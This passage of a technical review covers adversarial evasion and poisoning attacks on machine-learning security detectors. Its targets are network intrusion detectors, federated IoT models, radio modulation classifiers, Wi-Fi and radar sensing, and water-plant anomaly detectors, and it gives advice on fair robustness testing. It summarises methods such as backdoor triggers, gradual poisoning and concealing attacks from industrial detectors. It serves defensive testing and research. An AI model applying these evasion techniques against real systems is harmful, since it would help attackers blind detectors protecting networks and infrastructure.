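These are averages for gradient boosting on the botnet data. Filtering stopped nearly every attack but sometimes reduced accuracy a lot, because it also removed unusual benign traffic. On Windows malware, patching made the results worse in several tests, and in one it raised the attack's success rate from 59% to 68%.

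Severi and colleagues point out that an attacker could add less informative features to the trigger to keep the poisoned examples from grouping together. A tiny dose may have the same effect, since ten flows may be too few to form a group. The lowest dose Severi and colleagues tested was 0.1%, a hundred times the smallest headline figure from Spelter and colleagues.

They also tried selective amnesia, which erases what a network has learned by training it on random labels, then retrains it on trusted data. This cut the attack's success rate against the neural network from about 65% to 30% when the trusted data equaled 5% of the training set, but it didn't stop the attack with 1%. Trusted security data is expensive because experts have to check it.

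Some defences come with a mathematical guarantee. One splits the training data into separate parts, trains a model on each and takes a majority vote. With 250 models, ten poisoned flows can affect at most ten of them. If 136 models would flag a malicious flow without poisoning, at least 126 still will, which is a majority.

But each model is trained on only 1/250 of the data. Zaro's cleaned dataset contains 104 web attacks, so most of the models would have none in their training data. Severi and colleagues rule out defences of this kind because they reduce accuracy too much for detectors that must keep false alarms low.

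### Slowly changing what counts as normal

An attacker can poison an anomaly detector by gradually adding malicious traffic to its training data. The attack needs no separate trigger. Testers measure how much of that traffic the detector later accepts.

A simple detector might keep a running average of normal traffic and flag anything more than a distance r away. An attacker can send traffic just inside the limit, which pulls the average towards it, while benign traffic pulls it back. If a share v of the accepted traffic comes from the attacker, the average settles at a distance of

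v · r / (1 − v)

from where it started. With v = 20%, it moves by only a quarter of r, so the detector still flags an attack at a distance of 3r. Kloft and Laskov worked out theoretical limits for detectors of this type, according to *Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers* (2020).

A neural network doesn't have this protection, because it can learn a second pattern as normal without giving up the first. Nguyen, Rieger and colleagues (2020) demonstrated this in *Poisoning Attacks on Federated Learning-based IoT Intrusion Detection System*, using a federated GRU that learns the usual packet sequences of household devices. Home gateways train copies of it on local traffic. The attacker controls devices in some homes but no gateways, and mixes Mirai botnet traffic with the devices' normal traffic.

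The current model screens new training data, so the attacker can't add too much malicious traffic at once. In samples of 250 packets, the malicious traffic averaged about 37% of the benign traffic before the detector flagged it. The full set of experiments used traffic from 46 devices.

In a simulation with 100 gateways, the attacker compromised devices at 20 of them and added malicious traffic equal to 35% of the benign traffic there. The shared model then accepted all the malicious traffic. Each gateway had about 3,000 packets, so the added traffic made up roughly 6.5% of all the training data. Attacks on 5% or fewer of the gateways were less successful.

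Nguyen and colleagues also report that the model still accepted 100% of benign traffic. A detector that never raised an alarm would get 100% on both measures, so this result doesn't establish their claim that the model otherwise worked normally. A tester should also try malware that wasn't part of the poison. If the model still catches it, the attack has created a specific blind spot rather than disabling the detector altogether.

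### Why averaging more carefully can fail

Federated servers can use robust aggregation, which limits the influence of suspicious updates. Nguyen and colleagues tested two methods.

The first defence sorted the gateways' models into two groups by similarity and discarded the smaller group. With 25 of 100 gateways poisoned, it caught the attack when malicious traffic equalled 30% of the benign traffic. At 20% it failed, and after three rounds the shared model accepted all the malicious traffic. At that level, the poisoned models differed from the unpoisoned ones no more than the unpoisoned ones differed from each other. The defence also always discards the smaller group, so without an attack the server would discard models from unpoisoned gateways.

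The second method shrinks unusually large updates and adds random noise to the average. The attack still succeeded completely after four rounds when malicious traffic equalled at least 20% of the benign traffic. Shrinking large updates does little against poisoned updates of ordinary size. At the highest noise level, false alarms rose to 5.8% of benign traffic.

Honest sites can also have very different data because their devices and users differ, which makes a poisoned update harder to spot. *SecureDyn-FL* (2026) therefore tests its defence on sites with similar data and on sites with dissimilar data, with an attack rate of 50%. It reports accuracy on the labels under attack separately from accuracy on the other labels, which it calls "benign class accuracy". A reader could easily mistake this term for accuracy on benign traffic.

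To simulate a backdoor, *PenTiDef* (2026) changes a sample's label if the average of its values exceeds a threshold. This is closer to label flipping aimed at one kind of traffic, because it adds no trigger to the traffic. A defence that stops it may not stop a trigger like the TTL change.

### Do some architectures resist poisoning better?

The published results don't answer this, because the attacks are too different.

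| Study | Model | What the attacker can do | Dose | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spelter and colleagues | Feedforward | Alter training records | 0.005% of flows | 100% |
| Severi and colleagues | Feedforward with autoencoder features | Add harmless connections | 10% of examples | 63% |
| Nguyen and colleagues | GRU | Add malware traffic at 20% of sites | About 6.5% of packets | 100% |

Both feedforward networks take summaries of traffic as input, but their poisoning doses differ by a factor of 2,000. The attacker's access and the choice of features clearly matter, and could easily hide any effect of architecture. The GRU also had to learn to accept a botnet's traffic as normal, which is harder than learning to recognise one trigger.

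Convolutional detectors are missing from the table. Ariffin and colleagues compared a feedforward network, a CNN and a transformer with replay buffers, but only on clean data. *Poisoning Attacks in Federated Edge Learning for Digital Twin 6G-enabled IoTs* (2023) comes closest to a direct comparison. It uses a feedforward, a recurrent and a convolutional detector, and covers label flipping, clean-label poisoning and the targeted dropping of data in centralized and federated training.

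The TTL trigger would make a good common backdoor test because it changes packets rather than the features computed from them. A tester could poison the same flows and convert them into the input each network needs, so that all three networks are tested with the same attack and the same amount of poisoned data.

Trigger success would probably depend on the length of the flow. If only the first packet's TTL differs, by one, a feedforward network that takes the TTL's standard deviation as input would receive 0.3 for a ten-packet flow but only 0.1 for a hundred-packet flow. A recurrent network would have to retain information about the first packet until it classifies the flow. A CNN with max pooling could detect the change anywhere in its input, but only if that input includes the first packet. The tester should therefore report trigger success separately for short and long flows.

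## Testing detectors that read radio, radar and industrial signals

An attacker who sends a packet can predict fairly well what a detector will read. An attacker who transmits a radio signal can't, because the signal weakens with distance, reflects off walls and arrives mixed with other signals. If s is the legitimate signal and δ is the attacker's perturbation, the receiver gets

H₁·s + H₂·δ + noise

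H₁ describes the path from the legitimate transmitter to the receiver, and H₂ describes the path from the attacker to the receiver. Each path changes a signal's strength and phase (the wave's position in its cycle). Many tests add δ directly to a stored recording, as if the attacker's path changed nothing (H₂ = 1).

### Position, timing and power

Suppose the two-unit detector from the feedforward tests reads two samples of a radio signal. In those tests, lowering both inputs by 0.05 cut the score from 0.1 to −0.1, so the attack succeeded. If the path from the attacker halves the perturbation and reverses its phase (H₂ = −0.5), both samples rise by 0.025 instead, and the score goes up to 0.2.

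On a direct path, half a wavelength of extra distance reverses the phase. At 2.4 GHz, a common Wi-Fi frequency, that is about 6 centimetres. An attacker who doesn't know the path length to within a few centimetres can't be sure which way the perturbation will push the score.

The perturbation also has to arrive at the right moment. If a detector classifies 128 samples at a time and the receiver takes a million samples a second, each window lasts 128 microseconds. To tailor an attack to that window, the attacker would have to receive the signal, calculate the perturbation and transmit it before the window ends. A universal perturbation avoids this problem because the attacker can prepare it in advance.

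Transmitters have limited power, so radio studies usually cap the total power of δ instead of the change to each value. They report it in decibels (dB), where 0 dB means equal power and every 10 dB is a factor of ten. The perturbation-to-signal ratio (PSR) compares δ with the legitimate signal, and the perturbation-to-noise ratio (PNR) compares it with the noise. The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) links them:

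PNR = PSR + SNR

If the signal is 10 dB above the noise and the perturbation is 10 dB below the signal, the perturbation is as strong as the noise. A tester should state whether these ratios use the power the attacker sends or the power that reaches the detector, since most of the power can be lost on the way.

### Classifying radio signals

Modulation is the way a transmitter varies a radio wave to carry information. A receiver that recognises the modulation of an unknown signal can work out what kind of transmitter is nearby, which helps with sharing frequencies and military monitoring.

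In *Adversarial Attacks on Deep-Learning Based Radio Signal Classification*, Sadeghi and Larsson (2018) attacked a CNN that distinguishes 11 types of modulation. The network has two convolutional and two fully connected layers and reads 128 samples, each a pair of numbers that together give the wave's strength and phase. The whole experiment was a simulation on a public dataset, and they added the perturbation directly to the stored signal.

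Their white-box attack uses the gradient rather than its sign, because the limit is on the perturbation's total power. For each wrong class, it uses a binary search to find the smallest step size that works, then keeps the class that needs the least power. When the perturbation was as strong as the noise, the CNN misclassified every signal at all three signal-to-noise ratios they plotted.

They also built a universal perturbation from the gradients of a small set of signals, using the direction that accounts for most of the variation among them. At a tenth of the signal's power, it halved the CNN's accuracy, while random noise of the same power did much less damage. A version made on a feedforward surrogate with five hidden layers worked about as well, even after a random shift in time, so the attacker didn't need the CNN's weights or exact timing.

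A shift in time differs from a change of phase, however. In *Channel-Aware Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-Based Wireless Signal Classifiers*, Kim, Sagduyu and colleagues (2020) attacked the same CNN on the same data but simulated the signal's path from the attacker, including distance, obstacles and random fading. At low power, the 2018 white-box attack barely reduced the CNN's accuracy.

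An attacker who knows the path can try to cancel it by dividing the perturbation by H₂, but this wastes power. Suppose the gradient is 1 for each of two samples, and the path passes the first at full strength and the second at a tenth. Dividing by H₂ puts nearly all the power into the second sample. With a total power of 1, the score changes by only about 0.2. Multiplying the gradient by H₂ instead puts the power where the path is strong, and the score changes by about 1.0. (If the path also shifts the phase, the attacker has to reverse that shift.)

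This second approach is an ordinary gradient attack that includes the path in the calculation. An untargeted version, which accepts any wrong class, was the strongest attack Kim and colleagues tried at most power levels. But the attacker must know the path and the exact signal at the receiver, and must synchronize with the legitimate transmitter. They also describe weaker attackers, who know only how such paths typically vary and prepare one perturbation from many simulated examples.

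A perturbation designed for one receiver did not fool another that the signal reached by a different path. A defender could therefore compare the outputs of several receivers in different places. This wouldn't be enough against an attacker who knows all the paths, because Kim and colleagues also designed a single transmission that fooled several receivers at once.

Recent studies use larger networks and a wider range of attacks. *A JiT-Based Denoising Defense Method Against Adversarial Examples* (2026) uses a CNN that sorts signals into 24 modulation types. The CNN has six residual blocks, whose shortcuts carry information past some of the layers. The test attacks include Carlini-Wagner and AutoAttack, which combines four methods but runs for only ten iterations.

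One of the study's baseline defences trains on PGD examples that change each value by at most ε = 0.16. Each sample has two values, so the perturbation's power is at most 2ε², or about 0.051. If the average signal power is 1, this limit is a PSR of −12.9 dB, and at the study's SNR of 10 dB the perturbation has at most about half the power of the noise.

*Explainable Deep Learning Based Adversarial Defense for Automatic Modulation Classification* (2025) proposes a defence that improved accuracy at ε = 0.1 by about 25% under FGSM, 51% under BIM and 34% under PGD. Its separate attack detector was less accurate against the Carlini-Wagner attack.

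Recent receivers also use recurrent layers. *CNN-LSTM Hybrid Architecture for Over-the-Air Automatic Modulation Classification Using SDR* (2025) reports 93.48% accuracy on nine types of modulation, using radio hardware at SNRs between 0 and 20 dB. The study describes this as robustness, meaning robustness to ordinary noise. Sadeghi and Larsson's comparison of deliberate attacks with random noise shows that such robustness is weak evidence that a receiver can withstand an attack.

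### Deciding whether a channel is free

In spectrum sensing, a device checks whether a radio channel is in use before transmitting, to avoid interfering with other users. An attacker can try to make a busy channel look free, which causes interference, or a free channel look busy, which keeps others off it.

Hiding a signal and making a channel look busy call for different tests. An attacker can't easily hide a signal from a simple detector that measures received energy, because transmitting more energy will usually make the channel look busier. A neural network that looks for patterns may be easier to fool, because the extra signal could disguise the pattern. If the attacker wants the channel to look busy, any strong enough transmission will work because the channel really is busy. A tester should therefore compare the attack with random noise of the same power.

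Devices can also share their reports, since a wall may block the signal to one of them. Suppose ten devices each report how likely the channel is to be busy, and a central computer averages the reports and declares the channel busy above 0.5. If eight devices report 0.6 and two falsely report 0, the average is 0.48 and the computer declares the channel free. If it used the median instead, it would get 0.6 and declare the channel busy.

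False reports sent when the computer makes a decision are a form of evasion, and they become poisoning if the computer later trains on them. For instance, if it uses its past verdicts as labels, the network is trained to repeat the mistake whenever a busy channel was wrongly declared free. A tester should measure the two effects separately and state the share of dishonest devices in each test.

Kim and colleagues list earlier work on evasion of spectrum sensing and poisoning of shared reports, but give no success rates. In one poisoning attack, the attacker transmits while the victim is listening, so the victim records false data. Kim and colleagues also mention a backdoor in a modulation classifier, triggered by a phase shift. Radio paths also shift the phase, which could erase the trigger or activate the backdoor by accident, so a test of such a backdoor should include simulated paths.

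### Recognising people from Wi-Fi

A person moving through a room changes how Wi-Fi signals travel across it. Receivers already measure these changes using the preamble, a known pattern at the start of every packet. They divide the received preamble by the transmitted one to get channel state information (CSI), which a neural network uses to recognise movements or people.

If an attacker transmits during the preamble, the receiver's estimate of H₁ becomes

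H₁ + H₂·δ/s + noise/s

The attacker can therefore alter the network's input without access to the computer it runs on. The 2025 survey *RF Sensing Security and Malicious Exploitation* separates these physical attacks from those that change stored data. One attack it describes hides small perturbations in the preamble. If the device sending the packets adds the perturbations, they travel along the same path as the signal and are automatically synchronized with it, which removes two of the attacker's main difficulties.

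*Security Analysis of WiFi-based Sensing Systems* (2024) presents WiIntruder, a black-box attack that uses a separate transmitter to send perturbations into the room. The paper acknowledges that distortion in transit weakens such attacks. WiIntruder's perturbations are meant to work on many inputs and to vary enough to avoid detection.

High attack success rates in this field are hard to interpret without knowing how the attacker delivered the perturbation. *A Survey of Wireless Sensing Security from a Role-Based View* (2024) cites a universal attack on activity recognition that succeeded 95% of the time, and a later version that succeeded over 90% of the time without access to the model. These figures are second-hand, and it is unclear from the survey's summary whether anyone transmitted the perturbations. *Towards Trustworthy Wi-Fi CSI-based Sensing* (2025) applies a stricter standard to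 simulated attacks on several architectures, allowing only changes that preserve the natural links between neighbouring frequencies, antennas and moments in time.

### Recognising gestures from radar

Ozbulak, Vandersmissen and colleagues (2021) made the most direct comparison of convolutional and recurrent networks in sensing, in *Investigating the significance of adversarial attacks and their relation to interpretability*. They trained three networks to recognise six hand gestures from a low-power radar. The networks read 50 frames, each showing the distance and speed of objects.

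The smallest network, a CNN with about 650,000 weights that slides its filters across time as well as space, classified 74% of unaltered test gestures correctly. ResNeXt, a larger CNN with 8.1 million weights, reached 72%. The CNN-LSTM, which had 17.8 million weights and used an LSTM layer to connect the frames, reached 67%.

Ozbulak and colleagues altered stored frames and left physical attacks to future work. For each attempt, they chose a wrong gesture and tried to make the network classify the frames as that gesture. They then tested the altered frames on other networks, some trained on data from the same people and some on data from different people. The table gives success rates for BIM.

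| Network used to make the attack | Network attacked | Trained on the same people | Trained on different people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small CNN | Small CNN | 100% (white-box) | 79% |
| ResNeXt | ResNeXt | 100% (white-box) | 35% |
| CNN-LSTM | CNN-LSTM | 100% (white-box) | 13% |
| Small CNN | ResNeXt | 35% | 30% |
| ResNeXt | Small CNN | 28% | 19% |
| Small CNN | CNN-LSTM | 35% | 26% |
| ResNeXt | CNN-LSTM | 38% | 24% |

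The low 13% seems to come from using the CNN-LSTM as the surrogate, not from the CNN-LSTM being harder to fool without its weights. Attacks made on either CNN fooled the CNN-LSTM about as often as they fooled the other CNN. Larger changes are more likely to transfer, and among attacks that transferred to a copy of the same network, the median change was about seven times as large for the small CNN as for the CNN-LSTM. Ozbulak and colleagues conclude that the LSTM provided no extra security.

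Each attack also had a time limit, which penalises attacks on slow networks. This is probably why Carlini-Wagner, which needs more computation than BIM, had a white-box success rate of only 84% against the CNN-LSTM, compared with 97% and 99% against the CNNs. A tester comparing networks should give each attack the same number of steps rather than the same amount of time.

Some of the transfers may be errors the network would have made without the attack. A network that misclassifies 33% of unaltered gestures would give any particular wrong answer about 7% of the time if its errors were evenly spread, which is about half of the 13%.

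Another attack changed only the padding, the blank frames that fill the space after a short gesture. It succeeded against the small CNN in 84% of white-box attempts and against ResNeXt in 74%, and the attacker could prepare the padding in advance. But the software adds these frames after the radar finishes recording, so nobody can change them by transmitting a signal. An attacker would need access to the data inside the system, and could then replace the whole recording instead.

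### Hiding an attack on an industrial plant

Like Kitsune, industrial detectors usually learn only normal behaviour, because examples of attacks are rare. A network either predicts the next sensor readings or reconstructs the current ones, and the detector raises an alarm if the average squared error exceeds a threshold.

Suppose a detector monitors five sensors and raises an alarm when their average squared prediction error exceeds 0.01. An attack on a water tank produces errors of 0.4, 0.1, 0.1, 0 and 0, so the average squared error is 0.036 and the alarm goes off. If the attacker falsifies the first reading so that its error falls to 0.1, and the other errors stay the same, the average drops to 0.006 and the alarm stops. Changing one reading is enough here, but in a real network it can also alter the predictions for other sensors. For example, a steady level reading will look suspicious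 while water is pouring into the tank, even though each reading is normal by itself.

Erba, Taormina and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Concealment Attacks against Reconstruction-based Anomaly Detectors in Industrial Control Systems*, tested how well an attacker could hide a physical attack from an autoencoder. They used data from a simulated water network with 43 sensors and recordings from a real water testbed with 82. They compared three methods:

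- Replay sends old readings from a normal day.
- The search method has full knowledge of the detector and repeatedly adjusts the reading with the largest error.
- The learned method trains a separate autoencoder on normal readings and uses it to make abnormal ones look normal, without any access to the detector.

The table gives the detector's recall, so lower numbers mean better concealment.

| Sensors the attacker can falsify | Method | Simulated network | Testbed recordings |
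|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 0.60 | 0.68 |
| All | Replay | 0 | 0.07 |
| All | Search | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| All | Learned | 0.14 | 0.31 |
| Those on one controller | Replay | 0.36 | 0.64 |
| Those on one controller | Search | 0.34 | 0.12 |
| Those on one controller | Learned | 0.34 | 0.36 |
| Those on one controller, with no view of the rest | Learned | 0.39 | 0.45 |

Limiting the attacker's access protected the testbed detector well against replay attacks but hardly at all against the search method. Changing four of the 82 sensors cut recall to 0.12. The learned method still lowered recall to 0.24 with only 5% of the normal testbed data, or about 16 hours.

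Erba and colleagues conclude that replay fails unless the attacker controls at least 95% of the sensors. Their results only partly support this. On the simulated network, replaying hand-picked groups of fewer than 40 sensors caused more alarms, but replaying all the sensors on one controller lowered recall from 0.60 to 0.36. On the testbed data, the same kind of attack lowered recall from 0.68 to 0.64, although they describe this as an increase.

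They also tried the learned method on an LSTM and a CNN trained on the simulated network. Without concealment, the LSTM had a recall of 0.63 and the CNN 0.67. The method worked on both, and the LSTM was the most vulnerable of the three detectors. The LSTM read eight time steps and the CNN only two, so the difference could come from the amount of history as well as the architecture. *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* (2026) cites separate work in which attackers fooled recurrent industrial detectors by changing only some of the variables.

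Erba and colleagues also ran the autoencoder on the live testbed. They caused five faults by physically manipulating equipment, but simulated the false sensor readings. The detector caught four of the faults from the true readings and none from the false ones. This shows that an attacker could calculate false readings quickly enough for a live attack. However, the attacker in this test controlled every sensor, so it doesn't confirm the results for attackers with limited access. The detector also raised two false alarms of ten minutes each during seven hours of normal operation.

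The live test allowed ten seconds, but speed could matter more at other plants. On the testbed recordings, the learned method took about 5 milliseconds per reading. The search method averaged 0.6 seconds, with a standard deviation of 0.41, so it would sometimes have missed the next reading if sensors reported every second.

### Poisoning a plant detector as it retrains

Regular retraining exposes plant detectors to poisoning. In *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems*, Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai (2020) studied an attacker who falsifies a single sensor while the detector retrains. They tested only an autoencoder, gave the attacker full knowledge of it, and ran every experiment in simulation.

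The detector trains only on readings that didn't cause an alarm, so the attacker has to shift the readings gradually. The false readings must stay below the alarm threshold, and the retrained detector mustn't raise alarms on normal data, which would alert the operator. Kravchik and colleagues tried two methods. Interpolation moves from normal readings towards the planned attack in the largest steps that don't cause an alarm. The back-gradient method works backwards through the training process to estimate how each false reading would change the final network.

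They applied both methods to seven attacks modelled on a dataset from a water treatment testbed. Each attack counted as hidden if the method succeeded within 300 rounds. The table shows the results by the number of time steps in each sequence the detector read. One poisoning sample is a longer stretch of false readings.

| Time steps | Hidden by interpolation | Samples needed | Hidden by back-gradient | Samples needed |
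|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7 of 7 | 1 to 11 | 6 of 7 | 1 |
| 10 | 6 of 7 | 1 to 31 | 5 of 7 | 1 to 9 |
| 20 | 6 of 7 | 4 to 35 | 5 of 7 | 5 to 21 |
| 30 | 6 of 7 | 5 to 39 | 4 of 7 | 9 to 11 |

Longer sequences made poisoning harder, but most attacks still succeeded. Interpolation hid more of the attacks than back-gradient did, although back-gradient had generally done better on artificial wave signals. A tester who used only back-gradient, the more sophisticated method, would have overestimated the detector's resistance.

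The alarm threshold also had a large effect. Kravchik and colleagues normally set it at 0.2, on readings scaled to run from −0.5 to 0.5. They lowered it to 0.1 for three of the seven attacks, two of which had been too easy to hide. They found that 0.05 would have caused no false alarms on this dataset, so a carefully tuned detector might have resisted the attacks better than the table suggests. However, a threshold that tight leaves less room for normal changes in the plant.

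The simulation also leaves out the plant's response. In this scenario, the false readings reach the controller as well as the detector, so the controller would open valves or start pumps in response. Readings from other sensors would then change too, which could expose the attacker or make the false readings more convincing. A recording can't show which, so a tester would need a plant simulator that reacts to each false reading.

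## Comparing architectures fairly

Published comparisons disagree about which type of network is hardest to evade. *Protecting Machine Learning Models against Adversarial Attacks* (Shahbandayeva, 2023) recommends LSTMs over feedforward networks, and *Smart Defense* (Arqane and Boutkhoum, 2025) recommends a bidirectional LSTM. *Categorical Robustness Assessment for Machine Learning based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (Raj, Bastian and colleagues) recommends CNNs. *Detecting and Mitigating Adversarial Attacks* (Ibraheem, Sanni-Akintunde and colleagues, 2026) favors random forests over neural networks. *Evaluation of Adversarial Training on Different Types of Neural Networks* (Abou Khamis and Matrawy, 2020) found that no type was best overall. A systematic review, *Adversarial Machine Learning In Network Intrusion Detection Domain* (2021), also describes a comparison of a CNN, an LSTM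 and a GRU.

| Study | Models | Data | Attacks | Most robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abou Khamis and Matrawy | Feedforward, CNN, LSTM | UNSW-NB15, NSL-KDD | FGSM, BIM, PGD, Carlini-Wagner, DeepFool | Depends on attack and dataset |
| Comparison described in *Adversarial Machine Learning In Network Intrusion Detection Domain* | CNN, LSTM, GRU | CSE-CIC-IDS2018 | FGSM | CNN after ordinary training |
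| Shahbandayeva | Feedforward, LSTM | UNSW-NB15, NSL-KDD | Several white-box attacks | LSTM |
| Arqane and Boutkhoum | CNN-LSTM, bidirectional LSTM and GRU | TON_IoT | FGSM, PGD, DeepFool | Bidirectional LSTM |
| Raj and colleagues | "CNN", LSTM, random forest | ACI-IoT-2023 | FGSM, PGD | "CNN" |
| Ibraheem and colleagues | Feedforward, random forest | CIC-IDS-2017 | FGSM, PGD | Random forest |

These studies differ in their data, inputs, attacks and training, and any of those differences could produce a different ranking.

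### Setting up the comparison

A tester can credit a result to the architecture only if everything else is the same. The input is the hardest part to match, because feedforward networks usually take flow statistics and recurrent networks often take packets. If an LSTM given packets outperforms a feedforward network given flow statistics, the difference may be due to the input.

One solution is to record five values for each of the first 20 packets in every flow. The feedforward network receives these as a list of 100 numbers, the CNN as a grid of 20 by 5, and the LSTM as 20 steps of five values. The attacker can then change the same values under the same rules in all three tests. The networks should also train on the same flows, with later traffic kept for testing.

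An operator choosing between finished detectors may prefer to test each one on its usual input. The attack then has to change the packets themselves, because a budget of 0.1 on a single gap between packets allows different changes to the traffic than a budget of 0.1 on the mean gap. This test ranks whole systems, so it can't show whether the architecture caused the difference between them.

The detectors also need matching false positive rates. A detector that flags every flow is impossible to evade, and lowering any detector's threshold makes evasion harder but causes more false alarms. The tester should set each threshold so that, for example, 1% of benign flows raise an alarm, and leave it there during the attack. If the detectors still differ in recall on unaltered traffic, the tester can compare them on the malicious flows that both detect.

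Identical attack settings aren't necessarily fair, since 20 steps may be enough against one network and too few against another. The tester should tune each attack to each network until its success rate stops rising, then count a flow as detected only if no attack evades detection:

R(ε) = (1/N) · Σᵢ minₐ dₐ(xᵢ, ε)

N is the number of malicious flows. dₐ(xᵢ, ε) is 1 if the detector flags flow i after attack a with budget ε, and 0 otherwise. Leaving the flow unaltered counts as one of the attacks. If two attacks each evade detection on 30% of flows, an attacker who can try both offline may succeed on 30% to 60%, depending on how much the two sets of flows overlap. Averaging the two evasion rates would give 30% regardless of the overlap.

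Plotting R against ε gives a curve for each network. If the curves cross, neither network is more robust overall, and the choice depends on how large a change a real attacker could make.

Training the same network twice also gives different results. Suppose five CNNs, identical except for their random starting weights, detect 62%, 70%, 58%, 66% and 64% of flows under attack, while five LSTMs detect 68%, 60%, 71%, 65% and 61%. The LSTMs average one point higher, but a tester who trained only one of each could have found the CNN ahead by 10 points or the LSTM ahead by 13. With a standard deviation of about 4.5 points between runs, a tester would need about 18 runs of each network for a three-point gap to be twice its standard error.

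Networks of the same type can differ even more. Recall under the same attack ranged from 70% to zero among five feedforward networks in elShehaby and Matrawy's depth experiment. A tester should therefore train several sizes of each type and check whether the gap between types is larger than the spread within each type.

A fair comparison also reports the results for each attack type, along with the number of flows. The CNN that Zhang and colleagues tested went from the hardest network to fool to the easiest when the number of classes changed, mostly because of two types of traffic.

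### Five attacks, two datasets, no winner

Abou Khamis and Matrawy met several of these conditions. On each dataset, their three networks used the same five features and had an accuracy of 0.96 or 0.97 before any attack. The feedforward network had three hidden layers, the CNN had three convolutional and four fully connected layers, and the recurrent network had two LSTM layers.

All three architectures failed under attack, but the most damaging attacks differed by architecture and dataset. On UNSW-NB15, BIM and PGD reduced the CNN's accuracy by almost 50%, and the other attacks did less damage. DeepFool reduced the LSTM's accuracy by almost 85%, while the other four attacks reduced it by about half. On NSL-KDD, Carlini-Wagner did the most damage to the LSTM, reducing its accuracy by 90%, although it had been one of the weakest attacks on UNSW-NB15. Testing only one attack on one dataset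 could easily have made one architecture seem more robust than the others.

The 90% figure is the LSTM's drop in accuracy, not the share of attacks that evaded it. Shahbandayeva gives the NSL-KDD training set as 67,343 normal records and 58,630 attacks, and the training and test sets that Abou Khamis and Matrawy used add up to the same total. If their test set had the same mix, attacks made up about 47% of it, so missing every attack would lower accuracy by at most 47 percentage points, and false alarms must account for the rest of the drop. Even if the LSTM misclassified every normal record, it must have missed at least about 79% of the attacks.

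Their results also mix fixed-budget attacks with DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner, which keep searching until the classification changes. If either of these two attacks leaves many flows correctly classified, it may have stopped too early. If it succeeds, the useful measure is how much it had to change the flow, which the study doesn't report.

The dataset labels may also be wrong. The list of selected features puts "same-srv-rate" and "is-guest", which belong to NSL-KDD, under UNSW-NB15, and "sload" and "dload", which belong to UNSW-NB15, under NSL-KDD. If the results have the same mix-up, DeepFool's 85% and Carlini-Wagner's 90% should swap datasets. The main finding would still hold, because the worst attack would still depend on the network and the data.

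*Adversarial Machine Learning In Network Intrusion Detection Domain* compares a CNN, an LSTM and a GRU, and also varies the training method. After ordinary training, the CNN was the most robust to FGSM. Training on adversarial examples greatly improved the LSTM and GRU, with the LSTM improving most, according to the review. This is at most evidence that a network's rank depends on its training as well as its design. FGSM was the only attack used, so the recurrent networks may have learned to resist little beyond single-step attacks.

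The same review describes a study of encrypted traffic that compared feedforward, convolutional and recurrent networks with a simpler method, k-nearest neighbours, under the ZOO, PGD and DeepFool attacks. There too, which model was most robust depended on the attack.

### The case for LSTMs

Shahbandayeva argues that LSTMs are harder to fool because they carry past information forward, so an attacker needs more samples and time. The argument has some merit, because an attacker trying to disguise one flow in a sequence may have to overcome the evidence from earlier flows, which they may no longer be able to change.

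However, the argument applies only to an LSTM that reads several steps, and only if the attacker can't alter the earlier ones. An attacker who controls the whole sequence has more inputs to change, and in Liu and colleagues' work, altered flows helped hide later ones. Extra computing time is also weak protection, because the attacker can prepare many attacks in advance on their own machine.

Arqane and Boutkhoum base their recommendation mainly on accuracy. They compared three networks with ε = 0.1 for each attack. Every network was at least 98% accurate before the attacks. Each cell below gives accuracy, then recall.

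| Network | FGSM | PGD | DeepFool |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN-LSTM | 66.35% / 0.716 | 63.30% / 0.605 | 51.20% / 0.997 |
| Bidirectional LSTM | 70.98% / 0.846 | 61.14% / 0.246 | 61.13% / 0.925 |
| Bidirectional GRU | 54.89% / 0.553 | 63.15% / 0.352 | 38.12% / 0.565 |

The bidirectional LSTM, which the study recommends, had the highest accuracy under FGSM and DeepFool, but PGD reduced its recall to 0.246. If recall here means the share of intrusions detected, as the study's discussion of false positives implies, the network missed about three-quarters of them under PGD. An intruder who could choose any of these attacks would use PGD against it. The CNN-LSTM would be the best of the three against such an intruder, because its lowest recall was 0.605.

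DeepFool reduced the CNN-LSTM's accuracy to 51.20%, which led Arqane and Boutkhoum to consider the model vulnerable, but it still flagged 99.7% of attacks. Nearly all the errors were false alarms, which could overwhelm an analyst but wouldn't let an intruder through.

The networks may not have been tested on the same data either. Accuracy, precision and recall together determine what share of the test flows were attacks. That share is about 46% for the bidirectional LSTM under all three adversarial attacks, and between 49% and 51% for the other two networks.

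### A CNN without convolutions

Raj and colleagues recommend CNNs for production use, largely because theirs kept an accuracy of 95.5% under FGSM at ε = 0.01. The LSTM's accuracy fell to 85.0% in the same test. Their full results are closer:

| Attack | ε | "CNN" accuracy | LSTM accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 99.1% | 99.4% |
| FGSM | 0.01 | 95.5% | 85.0% |
| FGSM | 0.05 | 56.1% | 58.3% |
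| FGSM | 0.1 | 49.5% | 51.3% |
| PGD | 0.01 | 85.4% | 68.6% |
| PGD | 0.05 | 45.3% | 49.0% |
| PGD | 0.1 | 28.7% | 29.6% |

The "CNN" is well ahead at the smallest budget, and the LSTM is slightly ahead in the other four tests. The best argument for the recommendation is that small changes are the easiest for an attacker to make without breaking the attack, so a lead at that budget matters most. The LSTM's leads of 0.9 to 3.7 points could be chance, because each result comes from a single training run.

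But the network that Raj and colleagues call a CNN is a feedforward network, with six fully connected layers of 256 units each and no convolutional layers. The LSTM reads only a single time step, so it never uses its recurrence. The experiment therefore can't show whether convolution or recurrence makes a detector safer.

The networks also differ in ways unrelated to either property. The "CNN" uses batch normalisation, which rescales the values inside the network during training, and the LSTM doesn't. Raj and colleagues suggest that batch normalisation may smooth the loss and make small changes less effective. Adding it to the LSTM's fully connected layers, or removing it from the "CNN", would help show whether it explains the gap at ε = 0.01.

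Another problem is that the networks can learn when each attack took place. Their inputs include the flow identifier, port numbers and timestamp, and a random split puts flows from the same periods into both the training and test sets.

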